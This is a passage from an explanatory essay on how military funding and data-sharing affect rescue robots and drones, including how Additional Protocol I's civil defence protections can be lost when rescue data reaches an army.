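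Police work can also shape the equipment. Newsroom America reported that during the Department of Homeland Security's robot dog trial in El Paso, the programme manager's two examples of people who might need one were a tactical team deep inside a building and a bomb technician, not rescuers searching rubble for survivors.

In 2016, CRASAR wrote that the European Union and Japan were funding several civilian rescue robot projects worth $20 million to $35 million each, while the United States had no dedicated programme of that size. American rescuers therefore rely on the military partly because of budget choices.

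### Trust and access

Military ties could also make survivors less willing to trust rescuers. Some people who have lived under armed drones might hide from a rescue drone before they learn that it is looking for survivors, and the robots would then miss some of those who most need help.

There is little direct evidence of how military ties affect disaster response. The Swiss demining foundation FSD surveyed aid workers for a 2016 study. Most favoured using drones after natural disasters, but respondents were split on whether aid groups should use drones in wars. Aid workers know the communities they work in, but their answers can't replace asking residents.

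In 2014, international aid organisations in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected publicly when the UN peacekeeping mission there offered them pictures from its surveillance drones. The mission was fighting armed groups, and the organisations feared that these groups would see them as the mission's partners. Their fear was reasonable, because aid workers in such places depend on every side letting them through. But the pictures they refused might have shown where people had fled.

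Governments have turned away help with military connections too. After Cyclone Nargis in 2008, Myanmar's military rulers, who distrusted the US Navy, refused to let its ships deliver supplies by helicopter, and the ships left after waiting offshore for weeks. Nepal restricted civilian drone flights after its 2015 earthquake, partly because officials worried about what foreign crews were filming. Neither case shows that a government refused a rescue robot because it looked military, and no well-documented case of that seems to exist.

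Waiting for an export licence could also easily outlast the search for survivors, but nobody has published a count of rescues delayed this way. Some of the best-documented delays have civilian causes. Murphy recalls officials saying after 2001 that they should have ground robots but had to write standards first, and they are still working on those standards.

### How civil defence can lose its protection in war

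In a war, close ties to an army can put rescuers in danger. Articles 61 to 67 of Additional Protocol I give special protection to civil defence, which covers fifteen kinds of humanitarian work for civilians, including rescue, firefighting, first aid, and finding and marking dangerous areas. An organisation qualifies only if the authorities have set it up or authorised it to do such work and it is "devoted exclusively" to these tasks. Its staff and equipment may carry an international sign, a blue triangle on an orange background.

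Under Article 65, the organisation can lose this protection if it commits acts harmful to the enemy outside its proper tasks, or if someone uses it to commit them. The enemy must first give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to stop. Under the article, it does not count as harmful for civil defence workers to take direction from the military, cooperate with soldiers on civil defence tasks or help wounded soldiers in the course of their work.

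Under Article 67, soldiers who do civil defence work share in its protection only if they are permanently assigned to it and have no other military duties for the rest of the conflict. An army therefore can't temporarily lend a scouting unit to the rescue service and expect the enemy to treat it as civil defence.

Equipment becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, which its use alone can do, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A drone that a fire brigade bought with civilian money can therefore become a target if it spots targets for artillery. A former military drone may not be a lawful target if it now only looks for survivors.

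### One mapping team in a bombed city

Suppose that a missile has brought down a block of flats in a city about 8 kilometres from the front. The civil defence service sends four drones and two ground robots to map the ruins. The army would like the map too, since it covers several streets that its soldiers may have to defend. The legal position depends on what the service does with its robots and their findings:

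| What the team does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Maps the ruins for rescue crews | Protected as civil defence |
| Finds wounded soldiers and guides medics to them | Still protected |
| Searches for survivors under an army engineer's direction | Still protected |
| Warns everyone about gas leaks and blocked roads | Probably still protected |
| Sends sightings of enemy soldiers to the army | Can lose protection if it ignores a warning |
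| Scouts for the army at night | No longer devoted exclusively to civil defence, and the robots may be lawful targets |

The change in the fifth row could happen without anyone at the rescue service deciding to make it. If the service and the army use the same map program, and the robots' detections go to everyone on the network, an artillery officer may see an enemy patrol that a drone filmed on its way to the ruins. The supervisor, who was looking for survivors, may never have noticed the patrol. Article 65 also covers equipment that others use to harm the enemy, so the supervisor's good intentions would not by themselves preserve the equipment's protection.

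A shared server could be a bigger problem than the drones. If one computer at the civil defence headquarters holds both the rescue map and the army's information about the front, the enemy may argue that the building has become a military target. An attacker would still have to take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians, but the shared server would put dispatchers and radios at risk to save the cost of a second one.

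The enemy also has to guess what each drone is doing. Suppose the army flies 45 drones of a certain model over the city and the rescue service flies 5. A soldier who sees one and knows nothing else about it would be right to put the chance that it is military at 90%. Shared development makes this worse because it leads rescuers and soldiers to fly the same model. A different shape or colour would help by day. The treaty also lets the warring sides agree on special signals for civil defence, such as a radio code, though that takes some cooperation.

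These rules apply only to wars between states. The companion treaty on civil wars has no equivalent section, so rescuers in those wars have to rely on the general protection of civilians. Some attackers also ignore the law. In April 2024, a repeat Russian strike on Kharkiv killed three Ukrainian rescuers who had come to help after the first one. Keeping the robots separate from the army does less to protect crews from an enemy who attacks rescuers, and an early warning from the army's network might protect them better.

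### Weighing the benefits and the costs

In peacetime, the benefits of military ties seem to outweigh the drawbacks, at least in the United States. DARPA paid for robots, contests and test sites that no rescue service would have funded, and some of its machines were still being used in disasters ten years later. The main drawback was that the work didn't fit rescuers' needs well. Civilian budgets could correct that without ending the military programmes. Nobody knows how much better the robots would be if the same money had gone to fire brigades from the start.

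In a war, the balance depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Sharing is worth it for the rescue service only if

extra survivors found > increase in the chance of an attack × people killed in an attack

Suppose that sharing everything with the army gets the service better maps, which save one more person in every ten collapsed buildings, or 0.1 per building. Suppose it also raises the chance of an attack on the crew from 1% to 3%, and that such an attack kills four people on average. Sharing then causes 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 additional expected deaths per building, slightly fewer than the 0.1 lives it saves. If the chance of an attack rises to 4% instead, the additional expected deaths come to 0.12 per building, more than the lives saved.

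The rescue service can get most of the benefit at less risk if information flows mainly from the army to the rescuers. Rescuers can look at the army's drone pictures without doing anything harmful to the enemy. They can keep their own robots, server and detections to themselves, apart from hazard warnings that they publish to everyone. The army's drones remain lawful targets. An army that is losing ground may well press the service to share more, and the service will find it easier to refuse if it owns its robots.
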